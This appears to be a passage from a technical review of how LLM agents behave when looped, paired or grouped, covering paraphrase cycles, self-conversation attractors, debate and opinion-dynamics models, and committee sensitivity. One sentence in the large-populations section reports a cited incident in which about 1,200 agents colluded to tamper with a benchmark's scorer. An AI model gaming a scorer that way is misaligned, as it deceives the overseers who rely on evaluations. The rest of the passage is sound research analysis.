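An early study borrowed the telephone game, in which each player passes on what the last one said. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, passed 20 human-written texts through chains of 50 model calls, with instructions to rephrase each text, take inspiration from it or continue it. They scored the texts for toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length, and fitted a line to each score:

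$$x_{\text{final}} = I + s\,x_{\text{initial}} .$$

If the slope $s$ is zero, the starting text has no effect on the final score, so a flatter line indicates a stronger attractor. The attractor lies at the line's fixed point, $I/(1-s)$, where $I$ is the intercept. Open-ended instructions produced stronger attraction than restrictive ones, and attraction was stronger for toxicity than for length.

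This method can find only one attractor per score. Suppose every chain starting below 0.5 ends at 0 and every chain starting above 0.5 ends at 1. If the starting scores are evenly spread, the fitted line has its fixed point at 0.5, even though no chain ends there.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, looked at the wording itself. They had eight models paraphrase English sentences for 15 rounds, and the wording tended to alternate between two versions. In one chain, GPT-4o mini wrote that the filibuster serves as a "safeguard" in round 7, acts as a "protection" in round 8, and serves as a "safeguard" again in round 9. To measure the alternation, they used

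$$\tau = 1 - \text{average of } d(T_i, T_{i-2}),$$

where $d$ is the number of single-character edits between two texts, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The score was 0.83 for GPT-4o mini and 0.60 for Llama 3 70B, the model with the weakest cycle. Even 0.60 means that texts two rounds apart differed by only 0.40, compared with about 0.68 for a direct paraphrase. A text that had stopped changing would also score highly, but consecutive rounds differed more than alternate ones, which points to a cycle.

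The cycle arises partly because each paraphrase has to differ from the current text, and the model is much more likely to produce a few wordings than any others. If its most likely wording is A and its second most likely is B, then A leads to B and B leads back to A. When Wang and colleagues also required each paraphrase to differ from the text before the current one, the cycle grew to three steps. The loop between ATTITUDE and DISCIPLINE in the first section probably has a similar cause, since the model there had to give another word each time.

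The two-step cycle persisted under random switching between prompts and between models. It also persisted when 5 per cent of the text was edited after every round, though swapping words lowered $\tau$ from 0.77 to 0.62. However, the standard procedure made cycling more likely by generating ten candidates per round and keeping the most probable one. Choosing a candidate at random weakened the cycle. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) found that some chains of rephrasing or translation settle into a small recurring set of sentences, while others are still producing new ones when the experiment ends. The temperature and the starting sentence affect how varied the output is.

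### Loops that settle and loops that wander

Tacheny sorts loops into three regimes. In the *contractive* regime the text ends up in one region of the embedding space, in the *oscillatory* regime it moves between several, and in the *exploratory* regime it never stabilises. Tacheny ran an eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek model for 50 steps on one sentence about music, with two prompts.

When the model was prompted to write a more fluent sentence with the same meaning, each version had a similarity of 0.82 to 0.95 with the one before, and similarity to the original levelled off at about 0.75. When it was prompted to summarise the text and then negate its main idea, similarity to the previous version ranged mostly from 0.2 to 0.6, and similarity to the original was mostly below 0.2. The prompt alone can apparently determine whether a loop settles, which is encouraging for developers because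 they can change a prompt much more easily than a model. However, this evidence comes from one run of each prompt.

Tacheny uses "attractor" for the centre of any cluster of consecutive texts. The settling loop had five, two or one attractors in this sense, depending on how tight a cluster had to be. With the middle setting, the text stayed in one cluster until step 18 and in another from step 21 onwards. By the usual definition, the first cluster was not an attractor, because the text left it.

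Neither prompt produced oscillation, even though Wang and colleagues found it in a very similar task. One likely reason is the choice of measure, since edit distance separates two wordings of the same idea, while their embeddings are nearly identical. The rewriting prompt also let a sentence stay the same once it was fluent.

### Copies of one model

The best-known example comes from Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 4, which describes the company's tests of the model. Researchers connected two instances of Claude Opus 4 and gave them open-ended prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90 to 100 per cent of conversations, the instances soon began to discuss consciousness. They then thanked each other profusely, and by turn 30 most conversations had turned to cosmic unity, which the instances sometimes expressed in emoji or empty messages. Across 200 conversations, the word "consciousness"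 appeared an average of 96 times per transcript, and one transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic named this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and said it had emerged without intentional training.

With prompts this open, the model's own tendencies largely determine where the conversation goes. Anthropic's automated safety tests, which gave the model specific and sometimes harmful tasks, are better evidence of an attractor because they started far from spiritual themes. About 13 per cent of them reached the same state within 50 turns, which is striking, though most did not. When instances in the open-ended conversations could end the exchange, they did so after about seven turns, typically before the spiritual phase.

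In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) repeat a possible explanation from the writer Scott Alexander, that each copy returns its partner's positive tone slightly more strongly. This would work like the booksellers' pricing rules. If every message were 10 per cent more effusive than the last, the tone would be about 17 times as effusive after 30 turns, although no single reply would look odd. They still consider the phenomenon poorly understood.

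*models have some pretty funny attractor states*, a 2026 post from the MATS research programme, describes 30-turn conversations between copies of several models. GPT-5.2 tended to design frameworks and procedures. When the opening prompt asked for a conversation about climbing, the two copies ended up sending each other the same sentence about climbing grades. A system prompt that banned frameworks and decision trees worked at first, but a branching decision scheme had appeared by turn 22. Combining the ban with a set topic kept the conversation on climbing.

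The post also reports tests of OLMo, an open model with available checkpoints from earlier in training. The finished model's conversations had no consistent end state, but at one checkpoint from an early training stage, every run settled into repeating the same two messages word for word. Conversations were much more varied at a later stage.

A conversation can also leave an apparent fixed point. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 exchanged several empty messages before one wrote that the silence had itself become a loop, so an experimenter who stopped during the silence would have mistakenly recorded a fixed point.

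The patterns also change between model versions. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions* summarises results from Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The most common topic was consciousness for Claude Sonnet 4 (about 72 per cent), "performativity" for Opus 4.6 (46 per cent) and uncertainty for Mythos Preview (50 per cent). According to *Overview*, another summary of that card, 55 per cent of Mythos Preview's conversations ended in loops about being unable to conclude. Developers who upgrade a model should therefore repeat any tests of its long-run behaviour.

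### Debates between different models

Ko and Geiping mainly asked what happens when two different models talk to each other. They held 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, such as school uniforms and the death penalty. They instructed one side to support a proposal and the other to oppose it. The two sides ran the same model in *self-play* and different models from a set of seven in *mixed play*.

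Each reply became a point in a 384-dimensional embedding space, after they subtracted the average for its topic. Let $s_A$ and $s_B$ be the final replies of models A and B in self-play, and $m_A$ the final reply of A when paired with B. The *pull* on A is

$$\alpha = \frac{(m_A - s_A)\cdot(s_B - s_A)}{\lVert s_B - s_A \rVert^2} .$$

A pull of 0 means A did not move towards B's usual endpoint, and a pull of 1 means it moved the whole distance in that direction. The table gives each model's average pull and two measures from self-play.

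| Model | Pull towards partner | Spread across topics, last turn ÷ first | Separation from nearest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.67 | 1.31 | 1.81 |
| Nemotron | 0.59 | 1.51 | 1.50 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.54 | 0.60 | 4.08 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.52 | 1.48 | 1.55 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.44 | 0.63 | 2.05 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.36 | 0.87 | 2.39 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.27 | 1.49 | 2.31 |

On average, the final replies of two different models were 23.6 per cent closer together than in self-play. Those of GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano were 68 per cent closer, but those of Grok and Gemini Flash were slightly further apart.

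Claude Haiku moved least and clearly influenced four of its five partners more than they influenced it. With the fifth, Qwen, the difference was too small to be sure of. Partners also picked up Haiku's habit of commenting on the conversation itself. GPT-4.1 nano looks the most easily influenced, but it debated only one other model.

The pull scores need to be compared with chance. If $s_A$, $s_B$ and $m_A$ were three independent draws from the same cloud of points, the formula would give a pull of about one half even without any influence, because an off-centre baseline makes almost any other reply look like a move towards the partner. The differences between models are more convincing. Haiku's self-play endpoints vary about four times as much across topics as Gemini Flash's, so noise would probably make Haiku look more easily pulled than Gemini Flash, but Haiku's measured pull is lower.

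Ko and Geiping describe the self-play endpoints as "attractor-like basins", partly because every model's separation score is above 1. The score is the average squared distance between a model's endpoints and those of the nearest other model, divided by the spread of the model's own endpoints (their average squared distance from their centre). The average being divided equals that spread plus the other model's average squared distance from the same centre, so the score cannot be below 1. Two models with identically distributed endpoints would score 2. Three models in the table score less than 2, so the other model's endpoints are closer to the centre, in average squared distance, than the model's own endpoints are.

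The spread across topics is more informative, because it should shrink if debates on different topics are converging. It grew for four of the seven models. Grouping the endpoints by model gave a score of only 0.066 on a standard clustering measure that runs from −1 to 1.

The models still drifted to different regions when Ko and Geiping removed the opposing roles, and selected debates ended in similar places when repeated with three random seeds. This evidence supports a recognisable model-specific style and unequal influence between partners, but it does not show that conversations converge.

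### One-way and two-way listening

Li, Huo and Johnson (2026), in *Interaction Creates Dynamical AI Behavior Absent in Isolation*, tested whether influence requires a two-way exchange. They used two identical copies of GPT-2, a small model with 124 million parameters. A copy "listened" if its prompt included the other's messages. They ran the pair for 200 rounds with neither copy listening, with one listening and with both listening, and repeated each condition with ten random seeds.

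A program labelled each round as a failed output (F), category D, or anything else (O). At a temperature of 0.01, about 4 per cent of an isolated copy's rounds were in category D. When one copy listened to another, the listener's share was about 25 per cent, while the speaker's stayed near 4 per cent. When the copies swapped roles, the new listener changed instead, and both changed when they listened to each other.

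A prerecorded partner had nearly the same effect as a live one. The listener's D share exceeded the speaker's by 0.207 with a live partner and by 0.221 with a recording from a third copy. Giving the listener more of its own past messages raised the difference to only 0.029. An engineer may therefore be able to test a listener in a one-way connection by replaying recorded messages. If both sides listen, a recording leaves out the kind of feedback that made the booksellers' prices grow.

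Li and colleagues explain the shift with a three-state chain. Let $\lambda$ be the chance of moving from F to O in a round and $c$ the chance of moving back, and let $\mu$ and $d$ be the corresponding chances for O and D. In the long run, moves in each direction balance, so the share of D is

$$p_D = \frac{\mu/d}{1 + c/\lambda + \mu/d} .$$

Incoming messages raise $\lambda$ and $\mu$. For example, if $c/\lambda$ falls from 2.2 to 0.1 and $\mu/d$ rises from 0.13 to 0.37, D rises from 4 to 25 per cent and failures fall from 66 to 7 per cent. This fall is close to the measured difference in failures between speaker and listener, which was 60 percentage points. Two adjustable ratios can match any two shares, so the fit is not strong evidence for the chain. The example does show how one-way coupling can change a stationary distribution without creating an attractor.

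Because fewer rounds fail, the listener also has more rounds that could count as D, but Li and colleagues report that the main difference remains when they exclude failed rounds.

GPT-2 predates instruction tuning, the training that makes a model follow requests and behave like an assistant, so the experiment shows that coupling can change behaviour without any learned politeness or safety training. It cannot show how large the effect would be in a current model or which direction it would take. These copies often failed to produce usable text, wrote at most 35 tokens per attempt and saw only a few past messages. Li and colleagues treat D as a working label and compare its share between conditions without interpreting the absolute values, so a rise in D doesn't necessarily mean a rise in harmful behaviour.

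### When "attractor" is justified

The definition of an attractor fits text poorly. It relies on starting points being "nearby", which has no obvious meaning for text because adding a single "not" can reverse a message. The eigenvalue test in the first section requires a smooth update rule, and Tacheny explicitly does not assume that the model is one.

Randomness is a bigger problem, because a model like those in the first section, which will eventually produce any given string, cannot stay in one set of texts forever. Such a system is better called *metastable*, meaning that it stays in the set for a long time but eventually leaves. If the chance of leaving is 1 per cent per turn, about 74 per cent of conversations that begin in the set will stay there for 30 turns, but almost none will stay for 1,000. A developer who stops every conversation at 30 turns may need only the 30-turn figure.

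Longer conversations also fill the context window, so the software has to drop or summarise old messages. A pattern that depended on those messages may then disappear, and a test that ended before that point would not reveal this.

Convergence from many different starting points would strengthen the case for an attractor. The MATS post used five openings, but they were all slightly different wordings of an invitation to talk freely. Anthropic's safety tests began much further from the end state.

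Another is a perturb-and-return test, in which the experimenter inserts an unrelated message after the pattern appears and checks whether the pattern comes back. The experimenter also needs undisturbed continuations from the same point for comparison, since random sampling would make two runs differ anyway. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* applies this approach to dialogue, using neutral insertions and adversarial turns at different times. The repeated edits by Wang and colleagues tested whether a cycle survives constant disturbance, which is a slightly different question. Banning a pattern in the system prompt does not test a return either, because it changes the update rule.

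The third is prediction on conversations the researcher did not use to find the pattern. Bricknell (2026), in *Mapping LLM attractor states*, gave 1,000 long conversations to DeepSeek V3, asked it after each one what it was "feeling", and grouped the answers into five clusters. A simple classifier trained on half the conversations predicted the clusters for the other half with a kappa of 0.505, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But one reader objected that the question might have created the clusters, and suggested repeating the test with a very different question. The experiment also recorded only one answer per conversation, so it could not show whether the model would stay in a cluster. A stronger test would be to predict, from the first few turns of a new conversation, which cluster it will be in at turn 50 and whether it will still be there at turn 100.

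## How groups of language models settle on a decision

Developers often have several language models discuss a question and then give one answer. These groups are easier to study than the open-ended conversations in the previous section, because each agent can state its opinion as a number, such as the probability it gives to a diagnosis. Researchers can then compare the group's behaviour with equations developed long before language models to describe how people influence each other's opinions.

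### Averaging opinions

In the *DeGroot model*, from 1974, each agent replaces its opinion with a weighted average of the opinions it sees, which may include its own:

$$x_i(t+1) = \sum_j w_{ij}\, x_j(t).$$

The weights $w_{ij}$ are never negative and add up to 1 for each agent. The *Friedkin–Johnsen model* adds stubbornness, by giving the agent's initial opinion a permanent share $\theta_i$ of the weight:

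$$x_i(t+1) = (1-\theta_i)\sum_j w_{ij}\, x_j(t) + \theta_i\, x_i(0).$$

Suppose two agents start with opinions of 0.4 and 0.6. If each takes the average of the two opinions, both are at 0.5 after one round. If each instead gives half the weight to its own initial opinion and half to the other's current one, they eventually settle at about 0.47 and 0.53 and remain in disagreement.

Under both rules, opinions always stay between the lowest and highest initial opinions. Each new opinion is a weighted average of current opinions, so if the current opinions are all in this range, the new one is too. The same reasoning applies to every later round.

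This gives a bound without any testing. Friedkin–Johnsen opinions also settle. *Intransigence or compromise* (2026) states the standard result for networks in which every agent influences every other, directly or through intermediaries. If at least one agent is stubborn, all the eigenvalues that govern the update have absolute value below 1, and each final opinion is a weighted average of the initial ones. (Engineers coordinate robots with similar rules, and a later section covers what happens when messages arrive late.)

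The evidence that language models follow these rules is mixed. As *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) recounts, some researchers found that one or other of the rules fits small groups, but the agents in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026) did not reach the consensus that the DeGroot model predicts. That experiment used another language model to score each agent's text, which could have added errors. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) avoids this problem by calculating each agent's opinion from the probabilities the language model assigns to the digits of its answer, and still reports that classical consensus breaks down.

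### Hidden anchors

Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, noticed that agents often became more confident in the correct answer than any of them had been at the start, which the averaging rules forbid. They proposed that each agent has a fixed internal belief, its *anchor* $b_i$, and updates its opinion by

$$x_i(t+1) = x_i(t) + \alpha \sum_j \big(x_j(t) - x_i(t)\big) + \beta_i\big(b_i - x_i(t)\big).$$

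The first term is the agent's current opinion. The second moves that opinion towards the opinion of each agent $j$ whose answer the agent sees, and the third moves it towards the agent's anchor $b_i$, regardless of the other agents' opinions. The *consensus gain* $\alpha$ and the *anchor gain* $\beta_i$ set how far these two terms move it. The model is a DeGroot model when $\beta_i = 0$ and a Friedkin–Johnsen model when $b_i = x_i(0)$.

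Take the same two agents at 0.4 and 0.6, with both anchors at 0.9, a consensus gain of 0.3 and an anchor gain of 0.34. After one round their opinions are

$$0.4 + 0.3(0.2) + 0.34(0.5) = 0.63, \qquad 0.6 - 0.3(0.2) + 0.34(0.3) = 0.642.$$

Both agents have passed 0.6, the highest opinion either held at the start. Each round, the gap between them shrinks to 6 per cent of its previous size, while their average distance from 0.9 shrinks only to 66 per cent. They therefore agree almost immediately and then drift upwards together for several more rounds. An operator who ended the discussion as soon as they agreed would record about 0.64, although the group was moving towards 0.9.

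The idea has a precedent in the older Friedkin–Johnsen model. In the version that *Opinion Dynamics* (2025) describes, each agent has a private innate opinion as well as the one it expresses. If the two differ at the start, expressed opinions can leave their initial range there too. A wider bound still holds if the gains are small enough for each update to be a weighted average, because opinions then stay within the combined range of the initial opinions and the anchors. Using this bound requires finding out where the anchors are.

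Pokharel and Dantu analysed recorded discussions in which three copies of a model diagnosed a disease from a list of symptoms. The copies were arranged in a ring, and each saw one neighbour's answer. Each copy gave an initial opinion and then revised it over five rounds. The study ran ten cases with three models and three random seeds, for 90 runs in total. In one run on a COVID case, the probability that Llama agents assigned to the correct diagnosis rose from 0.60 to 0.93.

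The anchor model fitted these runs better than the averaging rules for all three language models, but this was inevitable because it has more adjustable parameters. For a fairer test, each rule was fitted to two seeds of a case and used to predict the changes in opinion in the third. The table shows the average share of the variation in those changes that each rule explained. A score of 1 is a perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average change.

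| Model | DeGroot | Friedkin–Johnsen | Hidden anchor | Runs that passed the initial maximum by over 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.44 | 77% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 23% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.13 | 0.12 | −0.94 | 27% |

The anchor helped a lot for Llama and made no difference to Qwen's average score. For gpt-oss it was harmful, with squared errors nearly twice those from always predicting the average change.

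The results don't support a universal law of group opinion among language models. The same equation predicts Llama moderately well but gpt-oss very badly, on the same task and network. Pokharel and Dantu conclude that gpt-oss follows "essentially linear consensus", but that seems too strong, because the averaging rules explain only about an eighth of the variation. The test for Llama was also fairly easy, since the held-out run repeated a case the equation had already been fitted to. A new question could have a different anchor, which nobody would know in advance.

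Some of Llama's score may reflect randomness. If an agent ignored the discussion and drew a fresh answer from the same distribution every round, the anchor model would score about 0.5, because an unusually high answer tends to be followed by a lower one. But the anchor gain would then be 1, and Llama's averaged 0.34, so randomness can't explain the whole score.

Later opinions that fall slightly outside the initial range are weak evidence for the same reason. Each run has three initial opinions and fifteen later ones. If all eighteen were random draws from one distribution, the highest would be among the later fifteen 83 per cent of the time. All three models exceeded their initial maximum by at least 0.02 in about 75 per cent of runs. Llama's larger departures from the range are harder to attribute to chance.

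A group can be justified in moving outside the range of its members' starting opinions. If two doctors start with even odds, run independent tests and each become 60 per cent sure of a diagnosis, their combined evidence justifies about 69 per cent confidence. But copies of one model that read the same symptoms have no independent evidence to combine. Llama's opinions moved the most, and its groups were right in 43 per cent of runs, compared with 57 per cent for each of the other models.

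A developer could also impose a rule instead of relying on the models to follow one. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) stores each agent's opinion as a number outside the language model and updates it with a Friedkin–Johnsen step. The agents still communicate in text, and every model tested distorted opinions differently. For example, the GPT models exaggerated them in both directions, while Llama shifted them all downwards. An exaggerated opinion can fall outside the initial range, so software that relies on opinions staying within that range would also have to clip each incoming one.

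### Why debate may not improve the average answer

An anchor can pull a group towards a wrong answer as easily as a right one. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, found that debate itself does not make agents more accurate in an idealised model.

In one model, each agent keeps a score for each possible answer and picks an answer with probability proportional to that answer's score. After each round, the agent adds one point to an answer's score for every agent it saw choose that answer, including itself.

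Suppose five identical agents all see each other, and each starts with three points for the right answer and two for a wrong one. Each is right with probability 0.6, so on average three of the five answer correctly. The expected belief in the right answer after the round is

$$\frac{3 + 3}{5 + 5} = 0.6,$$

exactly what it was before. In a particular debate it could be 0.8, if all five were right, or 0.4, if only one was. A quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value, whatever has happened so far, is a *martingale*. A gambler's money in a fair game is another example.

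Beliefs in this model settle, because a bounded martingale converges with probability 1. Five new points change them less as the total grows. But where they settle depends heavily on chance answers in the first few rounds, so two debates that start identically can end with confident and opposite conclusions.

Debate can make a majority vote less accurate. Before any discussion, a majority of the five agents is right 68.3 per cent of the time. After one round this falls to 66.7 per cent, although the average agent is as accurate as before. The agents have now all drawn on the same five answers, so they are more likely to be wrong at the same time, and a vote corrects individual mistakes best when the agents make them independently.

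Choi and colleagues tested groups of five copies of a small language model on seven benchmarks and found that a vote without debate was more accurate on average than the best form of debate. With Qwen2.5-7B, the vote was right 76.9 per cent of the time and debate 73.8 per cent. With Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 72.4 and 69.9 per cent.

They describe the accuracy of individual agents as essentially flat from round to round, as a martingale requires, which is true of most of the benchmarks but not all. On formal logic, the accuracy of Qwen's agents fell steadily from 49 per cent in the first round to 40 per cent in the fifth, which looks more like a downward drift than a martingale.

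The theorem requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it sees. Identical agents that all see each other meet this condition. Agents in a ring soon stop meeting it because they see different answers. However, the average over the whole ring still has no drift if they all started with the same number of points.

The more important assumption is that agents only count answers. An agent that reads an argument, checks it and finds an error has gained information that the model leaves out. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds a private critique of this kind and shows that beliefs drift towards the truth if the critique tends to favour the right answer. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) gets the same effect by weighting answers by confidence, provided that agents tend to be more confident when they are right. In the five-agent example, if right answers counted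 for 1.2 points and wrong ones for 0.8, the expected belief in the right answer would rise from 0.6 to about 0.64 in one round. If agents were more confident when they were wrong, the expected belief would fall.

*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) sets the martingale result beside a theorem by Hu and colleagues that gives conditions under which debate beats voting. The two results are consistent, because debate's advantage depends on whether the agents can recognise a correct answer when they see one. Choi and colleagues measured how much this ability would help by making agents keep any correct answer they gave. After five rounds, Qwen's accuracy on formal logic was 68 per cent, compared with 50 per cent without the rule. No real system can use this rule, because it requires knowing the answers. When agents instead adopted the previous round's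 majority answer 30 per cent of the time, the average accuracy of two-round debate rose from 73.3 to 76.3 per cent, still slightly below that of a plain vote.

### Decisions that turn on one word

Choi and colleagues' agents choose their answers partly at random. A developer can remove the randomness by making each model always pick its highest-scoring token and by keeping the hardware and software the same, so that the same discussion replays exactly. This is useful for an audit, but it does not show how the discussion would have gone under slightly different conditions.

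*Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* (Shimao and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) tested this in a committee of five copies of Qwen2.5-7B. The committee discussed three ways of financing universal health care for 20 rounds and then chose one. At selected tokens, the experimenters disturbed the model's internal activations once and checked whether any of the next ten tokens changed.

Whether a disturbance changed the transcript depended on how close the scores of the two best tokens were. A disturbance that shifts the difference between the scores by 0.02 can swap tokens that score 5.00 and 4.99, but not tokens that score 5.00 and 3.00. The transcript changed in 604 of 5,120 trials (12 per cent) where the tokens were nearly tied, and in none of the 2,560 trials where one token was clearly ahead.

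Some of the disturbances were as large as the activations themselves, far larger than a rounding error. Without the two largest sizes of disturbance, the counts were 142 of 3,840 and none of 1,920. Pushing the activations towards a tie changed the transcript in 43 per cent of trials, while pushing them away from a tie changed it in 2.5 per cent.

Shimao and Khern-am-nuai then let 15 of the changed discussions run to the end. The text stayed different in all 15. The committee's preferences or decision changed in four, including three that ended with a different decision. The researchers had selected these runs because a branch had occurred, so the results show that one token can change a decision, but not how often it would in practice.

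The researchers explicitly do not call this chaos. Chaos concerns how small differences grow over the long run, and they measured whether one choice flipped within ten tokens. A small difference can change the outcome without chaos if it crosses a boundary between two basins, as when two raindrops land a centimetre apart on a mountain ridge and end up in different seas. A near-tied token may be a boundary of this kind, and away from such boundaries the committee was very stable. The experiment also had no single-agent comparison, so it does not show that committees are more sensitive than one model writing alone.

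### The evidence for chaos

In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) argue that a single small reasoning model shows the hallmarks of chaos as it writes an answer, including sensitivity to its starting point within a bounded space. They made tiny changes to the numerical form of a prompt and compared the resulting runs. But in about 90 per cent of pairs, the two runs first produced identical tokens, and during this stretch the distance between their internal states could shrink. When a token differed, the runs jumped apart. An exponential curve fitted these jumps badly, and Jaca and colleagues concede that the discrete tokens prevent a robust estimate of the overall Lyapunov exponent. They suggest counting the tokens before the first difference instead.

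Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) measured the closest thing to a Lyapunov exponent for groups in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*. They ran five-agent committees up to 20 times on the same policy question and measured the average distance $D(t)$ between the runs' mean preferences at round $t$. Their index of instability is the slope of $\log D(t)$ from round 3 to round 20. The first four rows of the table show their results on a health question for commercial models at temperature 0, where identical prompts still gave different discussions. The last two rows are comparison values calculated for distances that start at zero and grow non-exponentially.

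| Committee | Slope per round | Rounds to double at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no roles | 0.022 | 31 |
| One model, assigned roles | 0.054 | 13 |
| Several models, assigned roles | 0.052 | 13 |
| Several models, no roles | 0.095 | 7 |
| Random walk, $D$ proportional to $\sqrt{t}$ | 0.051 | 14 |
| Steady drift, $D$ proportional to $t$ | 0.102 | 7 |

A positive slope is not enough to show exponential growth. Committees that drifted apart at a constant speed would have a higher slope than any of the real ones. The least unstable committee would also need more rounds than the experiment had to double its differences.

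These commercial runs also contained random variation from the provider's computers. To remove it, Shimao and colleagues ran a fully deterministic committee of Qwen2.5-7B agents on 12 policy questions, each in 20 wordings with the same meaning. The slopes were positive on essentially every question, and the wording often changed the final decision. Single-round judgements by the same agents were usually less sensitive to wording, so discussion seems to amplify differences.

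Even this cleaner experiment does not quite test sensitivity to initial conditions, because every agent received the scenario text again in every round. The rewording was therefore a permanent change to the system instead of a single nudge at the start. A permanent change can make two runs drift apart even when the system is not chaotic, just as two clocks drift apart if they run at slightly different speeds.

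Shimao and colleagues call the slope an operational index, not a proof of chaos. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) likewise notes that estimating a true Lyapunov exponent in such simulations would require further assumptions about the state, the randomness, the coupling between agents and the smoothness of the dynamics. Smoothness is probably the hardest to defend, because the single-model runs separated in jumps.

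The amplification is also not universal. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had models play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Describing the same persona in a different style reduced cooperation between two GPT-5.2 agents from 98 to 23 per cent. Against fixed opponents, the same change moved cooperation by only 27 percentage points on average. Interaction also enlarged the effect for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but reduced it for DeepSeek-V3.2. Here too the persona stays in place throughout, so the experiment measures sensitivity to a design choice and does not provide an exponent.

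The practical test for chaos in a group of language models is whether small differences grow exponentially over the rounds of a deployment. Under a strict definition, a deterministic model with a limited context window can never be chaotic, because it has finitely many states and must eventually repeat itself, which a chaotic system never does. But the same is true of every simulation of chaos on a digital computer, so it would be pedantic to reject the label for that reason alone.

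In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, chaotic dynamics had "not been seen in today's frontier AI systems". The later experiments do not refute this, because the deterministic ones used small models and the committees that mixed larger commercial models were not deterministic. Hammond and colleagues note that chaos is rigorously defined only for deterministic systems. Better evidence of chaos would come from giving a deterministic group of current models a single tiny disturbance and finding, from many different starting points, that the resulting differences grew by a similar factor every round.

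Developers have reason to worry even before the question is settled, because if a harmless rewording can reverse a committee's recommendation, an exact replay of one discussion is poor evidence about the next. Changing the design of the discussion can reduce the problem. When Shimao and colleagues let agents see only the last three arguments instead of the last fifteen, the instability index fell on all four questions they tried.

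## Large populations of language-model agents

The committees in the previous section had three to five members, so researchers could run them. Some deployments are much larger. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) cites an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and worked together to tamper with a benchmark's scorer. Running a thousand agents hundreds of times is expensive, and nobody can write out their joint update rule.

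Physicists have a similar problem with magnets and gases, and often solve it with a *mean-field limit*, which tracks the proportion of a population in each state instead of its individual members. For language models, this means measuring how one agent responds to each memory or message it could have, then writing equations for the proportions.

### Measuring one agent

The most complete example is *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, by Flint, Aiello and colleagues. The first section used its two-word model to count an agent's possible memories. The agents play the *naming game*, in which two agents meet at random and each proposes one of two words. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five exchanges, and its prompt does not mention that it belongs to a group. The researchers wanted to study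 bias, so they chose word pairs with social meaning, such as {man, woman} and {straight, gay}, but neither word in a pair is the right answer.

Flint and colleagues put each of the 1,365 possible memories into the prompt and recorded in a table the probabilities that the model assigned to the two words. A simulated agent looks up its memory in the table and picks a word with those probabilities, so the simulation never has to run the model. They made tables for eleven word pairs and four models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B.

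The 2025 preprint checks this shortcut against text that Phi-4 generated. With a memory of three exchanges, the table differed significantly from the generated answers for four of 64 memories, about as many as chance would produce at the 5 per cent level. Simulated populations also closely matched populations of live models in the three cases the researchers compared.

### Equations for the proportions

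Let $x_k$ be the fraction of agents with memory $k$, and let $P_k(i,j)$ be the probability that an agent with memory $i$ has memory $k$ after meeting an agent with memory $j$. In a very large population the luck of individual meetings averages out, which gives

$$\frac{dx_k}{dt} = \sum_{i,j} P_k(i,j)\,x_i\,x_j \;-\; x_k .$$

The sum counts agents that have memory $k$ after a meeting, and the last term counts agents that had it before. At a fixed point the two balance:

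$$\sum_{i,j} P_k(i,j)\,x_i\,x_j = x_k .$$

A consensus, in which every agent remembers only one word, satisfies this condition if and only if an agent with that memory is certain to repeat the word.

The eigenvalue test from the first section needs one adjustment here because the fractions must add up to 1. Flint and colleagues drop the fraction of agents in the consensus state and use a *reduced Jacobian* for the other 1,364. The full Jacobian would always have an eigenvalue of 1, which comes from displacements that change the total number of agents, and every consensus would look unstable. As before, the consensus is stable if the largest eigenvalue of the reduced Jacobian is negative.

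This is much like asking whether an infection spreads. Suppose everyone says A and somebody inserts a single B. The agent that hears it remembers it for five meetings. If it says B in 10 per cent of those meetings, the stray word leads to about 0.5 new ones and dies out. At 30 per cent it leads to about 1.5, and B spreads. (The full calculation also includes the agent's memory of its own words.)

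According to the preprint, consensus on either word is stable in all 22 combinations of word pair and model (GPT-4o or Phi-4). The eigenvalues therefore can't show which word the agents will agree on. The outcome depends on which basin of attraction contains the starting state, in which every agent's memory is empty.

### How the outcome changes with size

For GPT-4o and the pair {White, African}, the share of simulated populations that settled on "African" rose with the number of agents:

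| Agents | Settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

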